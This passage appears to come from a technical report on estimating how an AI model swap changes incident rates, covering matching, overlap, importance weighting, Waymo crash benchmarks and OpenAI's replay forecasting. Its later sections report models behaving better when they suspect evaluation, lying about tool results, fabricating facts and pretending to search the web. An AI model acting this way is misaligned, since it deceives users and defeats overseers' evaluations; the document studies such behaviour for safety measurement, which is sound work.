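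A topic model describes each message as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) tests matching on topic mixtures, using cosine similarity to find texts with similar mixtures. It also explains that propensity scores estimated from text are biased in general. The text gives only indirect evidence of the underlying confounder, so the estimated score may differ from the true one.

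General-purpose embeddings may preserve style and subject while losing the details that affect risk. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) instead trains embeddings to keep the information that predicts the treatment and the outcome. This method assumes the text captures all the confounding, which is doubtful for an AI assistant, since an adult and a child can send the same message.

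*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) derives conditions under which adjusting for an embedding is valid if and only if adjusting for the topic mixture is valid. For pretrained embeddings, researchers have to assume that these conditions hold. If distances in an embedding have little to do with the differences that matter in the text, adjusting for the embedding controls for the wrong thing.

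A message asking how to get into "my locked account" and one asking how to get into "my ex's locked account" could easily have very similar embeddings, though the second is much more likely to lead to an incident. Incidents are rare and tend to come from unusual requests, so good matches on typical messages give little assurance.

One remedy is to combine text with ordinary covariates. *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records* (2023) first limits possible matches to patients with similar propensity scores, based on numerical covariates, and then matches on text. A developer could similarly limit matches to conversations with the same language, product and tool access, then choose the one with the most similar first message.

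### Checking balance

After matching or weighting, the analyst checks whether the old cases now resemble the new ones. The usual measure is the standardized mean difference, calculated for each covariate separately:

d = (mean among new cases − mean among old cases) ÷ √((variance among new cases + variance among old cases) ÷ 2)

*Propensity Score Matching* (Wan, 2024) gives the common rule of thumb that a standardized mean difference d between −0.1 and 0.1 indicates adequate balance. In the example, 40% of new cases and 10% of old ones have tool access. A yes-or-no covariate with share p has variance p(1 − p), so the variances are 0.24 and 0.09. Their average is 0.165, which gives d = 0.3 ÷ √0.165 ≈ 0.74. After weighting, both shares are 40% and d is zero.

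The rule of thumb can mislead when incidents are rare. Suppose 0.5% of old requests and 1% of new requests concern a topic on which the old model has 2,000 incidents per 100,000 turns. Here d is only about 0.06, which counts as balanced. Yet the extra half percentage point would raise the old model's overall rate from 19 to about 29 incidents per 100,000 turns. A developer should therefore check the highest-risk topics one by one. *Matching with Text Data* checks balance on a list of key terms, and a safety team could do the same with words that often appear in requests leading to incidents.

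If balance is poor, the analyst can change the propensity score model and match again. *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records* notes that researchers can repeat this as often as they like, provided they don't use the outcomes to form the matches. But King and Nielsen read 230 articles that applied propensity score matching to real data, and only 6% had used any repeated check of this kind.

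### The dispute over propensity score matching

King and Nielsen argue that researchers should stop matching on propensity scores. They compare matching to two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomized experiment, a coin flip decides each subject's treatment, so the groups can differ by chance. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher pairs subjects with identical recorded covariates and flips a coin within each pair, so the groups do not differ on those covariates. Matching directly on covariates approximates the blocked experiment, but matching on propensity scores approximates only the completely randomized one, because cases with equal scores can be very different. For example, a medical question in German and a coding request in English might both have a score of 0.6.

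King and Nielsen derive from this what they call the propensity score matching paradox. Analysts often tighten the caliper to get better matches, discarding the pairs whose scores differ most. Once the remaining scores are nearly equal, the small differences between them are uninformative, so further discarding is close to random and makes balance worse. For example, two groups that each contain one man and one woman are perfectly balanced, but if one person is dropped at random from each, there is an even chance that one group is left with a man and the other with a woman. When balance is poorer, the results of different statistical models can differ more, and an analyst who can choose among them may settle on a convenient one.

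Wan replies that the paradox is not a legitimate concern. Mismatches within pairs go in both directions and average out over many pairs, but King and Nielsen measured imbalance with distances that are always positive and so cannot cancel. Wan attributes the growing imbalance only to the shrinking sample, and the bias in their demonstration to picking the largest estimate among hundreds of competing models. He also questions why anyone would keep tightening the caliper once the groups are balanced, citing earlier research in which a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log-odds removed over 90% of the confounding bias.

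*On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* argues that the proposed remedy, matching on the raw covariates, would worsen the shortage of suitable controls when each control can be used only once, because it requires closer matches than the propensity score does.

Much of the disagreement arises because Wan considers the average result over many repeated samples, while King and Nielsen consider the single data set that an analyst has. Both positions imply that analysts should stop discarding cases once the groups are balanced. A developer comparing two models has a further reason to stop, because the discarded old cases may include some of the few recorded incidents. King and Nielsen exempt weighting and stratification from their criticism, so a reasonable design would stratify on the strongest predictors, such as tool access, and weight for the others.

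### Waymo's adjusted crash benchmarks

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes comparisons that use direct standardization to test whether its cars crash less often than human drivers. These comparisons do not include earlier versions of Waymo's software, so they cannot show whether a software update made the cars safer.

Waymo's cars drive in different places from most people. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, divided three areas into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). They calculated the human crash rate in each cell and averaged the rates using Waymo's mileage as weights, as the example above weighted the old model's rates by the new traffic. In San Francisco, this weighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The table gives the adjusted human rate divided by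 the unadjusted one.

| Type of crash | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The adjustment changed as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes. The ratio in San Francisco was initially below 1 and rose above 1 as the cars moved into busier districts. Around Phoenix, Waymo's earlier vehicles drove only in the suburb of Chandler. The ratio for police-reported crashes was 1.01 for those vehicles and 1.14 for the ones that replaced them. Comparing the two fleets without adjustment would have biased the result against the newer vehicles, because they drove on riskier streets.

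Time of day also matters. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the fleet's share of miles driven overnight is four times that of the average human driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for location, day and hour together in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Human drivers who drove where and when Waymo does would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times those of the overall population. Across 127 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury was 82% below this adjusted benchmark, and its rate with serious or fatal injuries was 90% below.

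Waymo's injury-crash rate is well below the benchmark with or without the adjustment. If the rate is 18% of the adjusted benchmark, and the adjustment raised that benchmark by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71, the rate is about 25% to 31% of the unadjusted one. Two AI models are likely to differ much less than this. If a new model's crude rate were 30% higher than its predecessor's, raising the predecessor's rate by a factor of 1.4 or more would make the new model look safer instead.

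Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, which was funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Without adjusting for neighbourhood or hour, they found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Streetsblog SF (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes were reportable may explain the gap. The lack of adjustment for neighbourhood could also contribute, since Chen and colleagues found that location affected police-reported crashes most in San Francisco. The San Francisco figures for human drivers also covered Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate.

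*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles does not by itself make a comparison valid, because the result still depends on how researchers build the benchmark. People leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo corrects the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That alone would raise the benchmark by nearly half, about as much as the adjustment for place and time, and the true share may vary between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes, and still reports 95% fewer of them than the benchmark over 271.3 million miles.

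Other objections concern who is in the cars. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in their comparison involved an empty car, so there were fewer people who could be injured. Human crash rates also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a Waymo car could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person. The older cars in the human fleet seem to affect the comparison less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes insurance data in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars.

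Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences may remain within each cell. In the standardization example, a difference of this kind, the hidden mix of browsing and code, reversed the result. Nobody can repeat the analysis for most of Waymo's competitors because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes, crash rates require mileage, which only some operators publish.

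## Cases with no counterpart in the old data

Matching and weighting require old cases that resemble the new ones. In the standardization example, the old model had handled some conversations with tools, so an analyst could give those conversations more weight. If the assistant had gained its tools on the day the new model launched, the old data would have contained no conversations with tools to reweight.

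Old records can fall short in two ways. The product's new tools, users or abilities may bring requests that the old model never received, which affects any comparison across a model swap. The new model may also answer a familiar request differently, so what happened after the old answer is no evidence about the new one. This second problem matters mainly when a developer wants to predict a new model's results from what followed an older model's replies.

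### Overlap

Matching and weighting both assume overlap, meaning that every kind of new case also occurs among the old ones. In terms of the propensity score e(x), the chance that a case is new, statisticians usually require it in both directions:

0 < e(x) < 1 for every x

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) note in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that estimating an effect on one group alone requires only half of this condition. To estimate the old model's rate on the new traffic, a developer needs e(x) < 1, but it doesn't matter if some kinds of request in the old traffic have since disappeared.

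Weights become very large as scores approach 1, so many methods require strict overlap, which means that every score is at least a fixed distance η below 1. With η = 0.1, no score exceeds 0.9 and no old case gets a weight above 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

Recording more covariates makes overlap harder to achieve. Analysts add covariates to leave fewer confounders unmeasured, but D'Amour and colleagues point out that a larger set also better predicts which group a case belongs to. For example, the text of a first message might mention a product feature or a news story that did not exist a month earlier, which reveals the period the case came from.

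An analyst can test this by training a classifier to predict from the covariates whether a case is old or new, then trying it on fresh cases, half from each period. If e(x) never exceeds 1 − η, at most a fraction 1 − η of the cases that the classifier labels as new can really be new. If 98% of them are new, some kinds of case have scores of at least 0.98, and old cases of those kinds would need weights of 49 or more. The analyst should then check which covariates the classifier used. A mention of last week's football results reveals the date but probably has no bearing on risk, so the analyst can leave it out. The analyst must still account for a new tool, because it may well affect the incident rate.

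### Trimming and the question it answers

When overlap is poor, an analyst can trim the data by dropping cases with few or no counterparts. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) looked for the set of cases that gives the most precise estimate of an average effect. They found that, for a wide range of distributions, keeping only the cases with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is close to the best choice.

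Trimming can remove most of the data. In a data set on labour market programmes, Crump and colleagues' method dropped 2,363 of 2,675 observations, because most of the comparison group was very different from the people in the programmes. D'Amour and colleagues derive a limit on how much data can remain. If a classifier can tell the two groups apart with 97% accuracy, at most 30% of cases have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

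*Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* explains that dropping new cases also changes what a study estimates, from the effect on everyone who received the treatment to the effect on only those for whom the researchers found a match. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that such results may not represent the population that policymakers care about. For a model release, the comparison would cover only the requests that both models received.

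Crump and colleagues acknowledge that trimming changes which cases the estimate covers, and defend it for studies of whether a treatment harms at least some group. A safety team can likewise use trimming to show that a new model is worse on familiar requests, but not to show that it is safe on all its traffic.

In *The Bias Due to Incomplete Matching* (a 1983 report, published as a journal article in 1985), Rosenbaum and Rubin worked out how far unmatched cases can distort a result. They distinguished incomplete matching, in which some treated cases get no partner, from inexact matching, in which the partners differ somewhat. In their practical example, incomplete matching could cause severe bias. They avoided this bias by matching every treated case to the nearest available control, which left only a small bias from inexact matches.

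For a model swap, the bias from dropping unmatched cases is:

effect on matched cases − effect on all new cases
= unmatched share × (effect on matched cases − effect on unmatched cases)

The bias is therefore small if few cases lack a match or if the swap affected both kinds of traffic equally.

Rosenbaum and Rubin's remedy works when the nearest control is reasonably similar. For a conversation in which the new model logged into a website and filled in a form, the nearest old case might be one where a user asked how to fill in the form. Pairing them avoids leaving the new case unmatched but compares two different tasks. A developer should match a new case only when an old one falls within a set distance, and report the unmatched cases separately.

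### Why unmatched cases may be the riskiest

Incidents are probably more common among requests with no counterpart in the old data, for several reasons. A model that can send email can do damage that a model limited to drafting it cannot. People who try to get around the rules keep inventing new approaches, and the developer built its filters and safety training around the old ones. New uses can also be inherently more dangerous, as driving in San Francisco was for Waymo's cars.

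Some new requests will be harmless, for example if a new spreadsheet feature attracts accountants. The developer can check this because the logs contain the new model's rate on the unmatched requests, though not the old model's.

Suppose that 80% of the new traffic has a match in the old records. On this traffic the old model's rate is 20 incidents per 100,000 turns and the new model's is 16, a reduction of 20%. On the unmatched 20%, the new model's rate is 60. Its overall rate is

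0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 60 = 24.8

If r is the old model's unknown rate on the unmatched requests, its overall rate would have been

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × r = 16 + 0.2r

The two are equal when r = 44. Below that, the old model would have been safer on the new traffic as a whole.

| Old model's rate on unmatched requests (r) | Old model's overall rate | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0 | 1.24 |
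| 44 | 24.8 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 28.0 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 36.0 | 0.69 |

If the team knows only that r lies between 20 and 100, the new model's rate could be anywhere from 24% higher to 31% lower. More old records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

The team has to defend the range with evidence from elsewhere. The lower end might be the old model's rate on matched traffic, and the upper end its rate on the riskiest requests it did receive. Without such evidence, r could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000. The lower limit of 0 means that the new model's rate is at most 24.8 ÷ 16 = 1.55 times the old one, but the upper limit rules out almost nothing.

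The break-even rate is often easier to discuss than the range, because safety staff who know the old model may be confident that r was above or below 44 even if they have no good estimate of it. The break-even rate also depends on how much traffic is unmatched. It would be 54 if the unmatched share were 40% instead of 20% and the other rates were unchanged.

Sometimes the meaning of r is unclear. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes a philosophical difficulty about counterfactual outcomes for cases with a propensity score of 0 or 1. If the old model had no browser, its rate on browsing tasks could mean the rate for the service as it was or the rate for the old model with the new browser attached. A developer that wants to know what the release did to the service needs the first rate, which may be close to zero because the assistant would have replied that it could not browse.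 The second rate could be high, and a developer needs it to find out which model is safer.

### Reusing the outcomes of old answers

A developer may also want to know how a new model would have done on requests that the old one received. If a grader can recognize an incident from the reply alone, the developer can generate new replies to the old requests and grade them. According to Bottou and colleagues, replaying data this way requires knowing every causal step between the change and the measurement. When the outcome depends on what a user did after reading the reply, nobody knows all those steps, and the log records only what followed the old reply.

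Importance weighting reuses these recorded outcomes by giving more weight to replies that the new model is more likely to produce. If Y is 1 when a harmful outcome followed the reply and 0 otherwise, then

estimated rate with the new model
= average over logged cases of Y × P(new model gives this reply) ÷ P(old model gives this reply)

Suppose users ask about a medicine, and the old model answers directly 80% of the time and refers them to a pharmacist 20% of the time. Harm follows 50 of every 100,000 direct answers and 5 of every 100,000 referrals, so the old rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41 per 100,000. A new model answers directly 30% of the time and refers users 70% of the time. Direct answers in the log get a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and referrals get 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5. The estimated rate with the new model is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5 = 18.5 per 100,000.

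Now suppose that the new model answers directly 30% of the time, refers the user 60% of the time, and writes a personal dosing schedule 10% of the time. The old model never wrote such schedules, so no reweighting of its logged cases can represent them. The calculation gives 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 18 per 100,000, which is correct only if the schedules never cause harm. The weights average 0.9 instead of 1, which shows that some of the new model's responses are missing from the old data. But if nothing is known about how often the schedules lead to harm, the true rate could be anywhere from 18 to 10,018 per 100,000.

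Bottou and colleagues use the same kind of bound for replies that the old system rarely produced. They set any weight above a ceiling to zero, then allow for the worst and best outcomes in the part they removed. This gives an inner and an outer interval. A wide outer interval means the sample is too small, so collecting more of the same data will help. A wide inner interval means the old system rarely or never did what the new one would do, so the developer needs a different kind of data.

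Researchers tested the approach on Bing, where a threshold controls which advertisements appear prominently on a results page. For five weeks they multiplied the threshold by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.75, and recorded 22 million pages. They used this data to estimate what would have happened with other settings. Results from a separate group of pages with thresholds about 18% lower closely matched the estimates, but the uncertainty due to limited exploration grew sharply outside the range of thresholds the experiment had covered.

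Language models also generate text partly at random, so the probabilities in the formula exist, but the weights become extreme for long replies. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the new model gives each token in a 200-token reply a 5% higher probability than the old model did, the weight is about 17,000. If it gives each a 5% lower probability, the weight is about 0.00004. A few replies would then determine the whole estimate. Sorting replies into several types, as in the medicine example, avoids this but assumes that replies of the same type lead to harm equally often.

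### Bounds from an earlier trial

*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) deals with models that always give the same output for the same patient. In its main example, hospitals take part in a randomized trial of models that alert doctors to patients who may be about to fall ill. The developer later builds another model and wants to know, without running a new trial, how patients would fare if hospitals used it.

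They assume that a patient's outcome depends on the patient, the model's output and the model's overall performance, since doctors may ignore alerts from a model that is often wrong. They then add three assumptions:

- With the same output, better performance never leads to a worse outcome.
- A neutral output, such as no alert, has the same result whatever the model's performance.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

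For each kind of patient, the method uses trial data from models that gave the same output as the new model. If the output was neutral or the earlier model performed equally well, the recorded average outcome also applies to the new model. Otherwise, a worse-performing model gives a lower bound on the new model's average outcome, and a better-performing one gives an upper bound. If no model in the trial gave that output, the bounds are the minimum and maximum possible outcomes. Chen and Oberst prove that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

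A simulated trial of 5,000 patients in four equally common groups illustrates the method. One arm never gave alerts, one gave them for the second group, and one gave them for the third and fourth. No arm gave alerts for the first group, whose patients were the most likely to fall ill but would have gained little from one. The table shows two untested models. Its figures are calculated from the simulation's parameters and exclude sampling error.

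| Groups for which the new model alerts | Accuracy | True survival rate | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, third and fourth | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |
| First and second | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |

The survival rate is lower with the more accurate model, and the bounds are tight enough to show this. Nearly all the uncertainty about that model comes from the first group, which contains a quarter of the patients. The trial has no record of alerts for them, so their survival rate with the model could be anything from 0 to 100%.

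These bounds are much less useful for rare incidents. If 1% of a new model's replies have no earlier equivalent, the bounds on its incident rate are at least 1,000 per 100,000 apart, much too far apart to detect a change from 19 to 37 per 100,000. The gap can stay below 5 per 100,000 only if fewer than one reply in 20,000 lacks an equivalent. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that their bounds are pessimistic, and suggest that it could sometimes be reasonable to assume that new alerts do no harm.

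The method also needs a randomized trial, which a developer with only historical records does not have. Researchers can use a trial of two or more models with different performance to check the assumptions about performance and neutral outputs. If they hold, patients assigned to the better-performing model should do no worse where the models gave the same output, and patients should do equally well where both models gave no alert. Without randomization, a difference in outcomes could also come from differences between the patient groups.

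### Reusing patients when two models agree

A design called BRIDGE, by Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, combines old records with a new trial. It applies to models that flag patients as high-risk. In the version they focus on, researchers randomly assign the flagged patients to an extra intervention, such as an MRI scan, or to standard care. When a new model replaces the old one, the researchers run it on the old patients' data. They reuse the records of patients whom both models flag and recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags. If c is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flags, then

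overall effect = c × (effect when both models flag the patient) + (1 − c) × (effect when only the new model does)

Trimming would keep only the first term. BRIDGE instead collects new data for the second term, so the answer still covers everyone the new model flags.

How much researchers can reuse depends on how similar the models are. Nercessian and colleagues took the 5% of cases that each new model rated as most at risk and counted how many an earlier model also placed in its top 5%. For two sepsis models that differed only in their input data, the overlap was 64.8%. The breast cancer model Mirai shared 46.6% of its top cases with its predecessor, but only 2.5% with a model that the same team trained to measure breast density instead of cancer risk.

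They then calculated the size of a hypothetical MRI trial for Mirai, assuming that 2% of high-risk patients develop cancer and that scans reduce the relevant outcome by 30%. A conventional trial would need 20,392 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If a trial of Mirai's predecessor had already been completed, researchers could reuse 9,503 of its records and recruit 10,889 new patients, saving about $2.85 million on scans. This assumes that the old records are valid for the new comparison.

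Nercessian and colleagues give a checklist for judging this. The two trials should have similar patients, use the same intervention and measure outcomes the same way, and their doctors should follow the model's advice to the same degree. Even patients with identical scans may not be comparable if the trials took place at different times. If more high-risk women now take a preventive drug, for instance, fewer will develop cancer than in the earlier trial.

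BRIDGE also assumes that a patient with a given prediction receives the same care whichever model made the prediction. Chen and Oberst reject this assumption, since doctors may respond differently to the same alert from a model they trust less. Similarly, users of an AI assistant may follow bad advice more often if it comes from a new model with a better reputation, even when the advice is word for word the same.

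### What counts as agreement between written answers

Both methods depend on deciding when two models gave the same output. This is easy for alerts, but two written answers are almost never identical, and a model may answer the same question differently the second time. A developer therefore has to choose how similar two answers must be to count as the same, and every choice has drawbacks.

Matching answers by broad categories such as "refused" and "helped" yields many matches, but two helpful answers about a medicine can differ in one digit of the dose. Requiring a close match in meaning reduces the risk of treating such answers as the same, but leaves fewer cases to reuse. Matching answers by a grader's safety label is circular if that label is also the outcome, because the models then have equal incident rates on the reused cases by definition.

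A developer can test a definition of matching answers by having the old model answer each request twice in a setting where the developer can observe the outcomes. If matching answers often lead to different outcomes, the definition is too loose, because the developer could not predict even the old model's results from its own records.

Two models are less likely to agree throughout a longer conversation. If they have a 90% chance of agreeing on each turn, independently of the other turns, they agree throughout 35% of ten-turn conversations and about 0.5% of 50-step agent runs. After the first disagreement, the rest of the log records a conversation the new model would not have had.

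Agreement is easier to define when the output has a fixed form. Two agents that run the same command on identical copies of a system will usually get the same result, so the developer can reuse the old result. The same may be true of a decision to send a conversation to a human reviewer. For most other replies, the developer has to obtain and judge the new model's own answer.

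## Running the new model on logged traffic

Replay obtains the new model's answer directly. The developer takes a logged conversation up to and including a user message (the prefix), removes the reply that followed, and has a chosen model write a new one. If both models answer the same prefixes, each request serves as its own control:

model effect = average over prefixes of (Y of the new model's reply − Y of the old model's reply)

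As before, Y is 1 if the reply is an incident and 0 otherwise. The two replies in each pair answer the same conversation, so they are matched even on features that no covariate records. Matching on embeddings might pair a message about "my locked account" with one about "my ex's locked account", but replay gives both models the same message. The analyst doesn't need to estimate a propensity score or drop unmatched cases. The developer does need a working copy of each model and a test environment in which the models behave as they do in the live product, and the environment has proved harder to provide.

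### OpenAI's procedure

Williams and colleagues use replay, which they call deployment simulation, to forecast how often a model will misbehave before OpenAI releases it. They work in five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from the recent traffic of the model now in service, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply to each prefix in an environment that resembles the live product.
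3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for every category, and grades the replies. The resulting incident rates are the forecast, and the team freezes them.
5. After the release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

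Suppose a logged conversation has three user messages and the team draws the second. The prefix then contains the first message, the old model's reply to it and the second message. The candidate writes its own reply to the second message, and the team discards the rest of the logged conversation.

Real prefixes also make it harder for a model to recognize a test, which matters because models sometimes behave better when they think someone is evaluating them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labelled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The share was at least 98.9% for conventional tests, which included coding and mathematics benchmarks.

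They write X → Y for a replay in which model X writes the replies and the prefixes come from model Y's deployment. The arrow is easy to read backwards. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the old model and GPT-5.4 as the new one, there are four possible replays. Each corresponds to one of the rates R(m, t) used earlier, the incident rate of model m on traffic from period t.

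| Replay | Who writes the replies | Source of the prefixes | Rate it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.2 | New model | Old traffic | R(new, before), the forecast |
| 5.2 → 5.2 | Old model | Old traffic | R(old, before), which the logs also contain |
| 5.4 → 5.4 | New model | New traffic | R(new, after), which the logs also contain |
| 5.2 → 5.4 | Old model | New traffic | R(old, after), the counterfactual rate |

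The second and third replays show how much a replayed rate differs from a production rate when the model and the traffic are the same.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, and those for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes. This gave 60 forecasts to compare with actual rates.

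The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 turns, and any method that can tell common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour will produce a high correlation over such a range. The median error is more informative. OpenAI puts it at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

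A release decision may only require knowing whether a rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. In the nine disallowed-content categories that have these tests, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three releases. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 20 categories, replay was right in 84% of the cases with changes this large.

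The difficult prompts failed to predict the direction of change in six cases, three of which concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict any change, but the production rate rose or fell by a factor of between 2.5 and 18. Excluding these three ties, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases. Replay was wrong once, on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

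Replay did less well against the assumption that the old model's rate would continue, and was no more accurate on average for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.66, where a value near zero would have favoured replay). The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of incidents. This rule tends to give the most weight to errors in common categories, and three categories largely decided the result.

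| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which a forecast based on the old rate could not do. But it predicted less than half of the fabricated facts that occurred, and the two results almost exactly cancel in the scoring. Calculator hacking, in which the model pretends to search the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1 and accounts for nearly nine tenths of replay's remaining net disadvantage. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Anyone comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone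 can rely on the method in its current form.

In the only positive test of the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers found afterwards that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of production traffic found nothing new. If the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, any new kind of misalignment was unlikely to be more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. Both the audit and the forecast can miss rarer behaviour, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

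### A forecast amended after release

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by depositing their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules with a public registry before looking at the results. This reduced, but did not eliminate, the risk that they would adjust the method until it gave an answer they liked.

The team filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the replay environment more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, well after the release. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the production outcomes until the next day. The amendment changed the forecasts but not the categories, measurement window or statistical tests. OpenAI's post of June 2026 calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered, but the paper more carefully calls them blind to the outcomes and notes that the team did not produce them entirely before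 deployment.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered figures. One was the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, described earlier, which had made the old rate look like a much worse predictor than it was. In the April version, replay had a better average score than the old rate, though the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.20). After the correction, the old rate had the better average score. The other mistake had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. With both mistakes corrected, replay still had a better average score than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047, compared with 0.006 before), but the researchers no longer count this as a confirmed hypothesis because they made the correction after seeing the results.

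Both corrections made replay look worse, which is some reason to trust the team's account of them.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product or because the old prefixes differ from the new ones. Running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic separates the two:

production rate of GPT-5.4 ÷ rate in 5.4 → 5.2
= [production rate of GPT-5.4 ÷ rate in 5.4 → 5.4] × [rate in 5.4 → 5.4 ÷ rate in 5.4 → 5.2]

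In the first bracket, the model and the deployment are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. In the second, only the prefixes differ.

The two errors can cancel out. Suppose the production rate is 40, the rate in 5.4 → 5.4 is 20 and the rate in 5.4 → 5.2 is 40. The forecast is right, but only because the environment misses half the incidents and the prefixes happen to be twice as risky. A developer that checked only the final forecast would trust the method too much.

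Williams and colleagues had expected the prefixes to matter more than they did. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Without environment error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a fixable software difference, since they had generated the replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since changed this.

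The prefix error was small for models released within months of each other that had similar capabilities. The researchers warn that their results don't show how well replay would work after a sudden change in capabilities. The overlap problem also applies in that case, because old conversations contain few requests that depend on the new abilities.

### Comparing one replay with another

A developer could set the new model's replayed rate against the old model's production rate. But the first figure contains the errors of the replay environment and the second does not. It is usually safer to replay both models on the same prefixes and divide one result by the other:

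estimated rate ratio = rate in (new → old) ÷ rate in (old → old)

If the environment causes the developer to miss the same share of incidents for both models, the error cancels when one model's incident rate is divided by the other's. The study's figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 indicate roughly how well this works. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | GPT-5.2 replayed | GPT-5.4 replayed | GPT-5.4 in production |
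|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 11.4 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 14.3 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 100.3 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

For violence, replay produced rates about a sixth too low for both models. The rate rose by 21% between the two replays and by 20% in production. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's production rate would have shown almost no change. For harassment, the same comparison would have shown a fall of 35%, while comparing the two replays shows a fall of 3%. The production rate actually rose by 13%, so comparing the replays gives a much closer estimate, but still one with the wrong sign.

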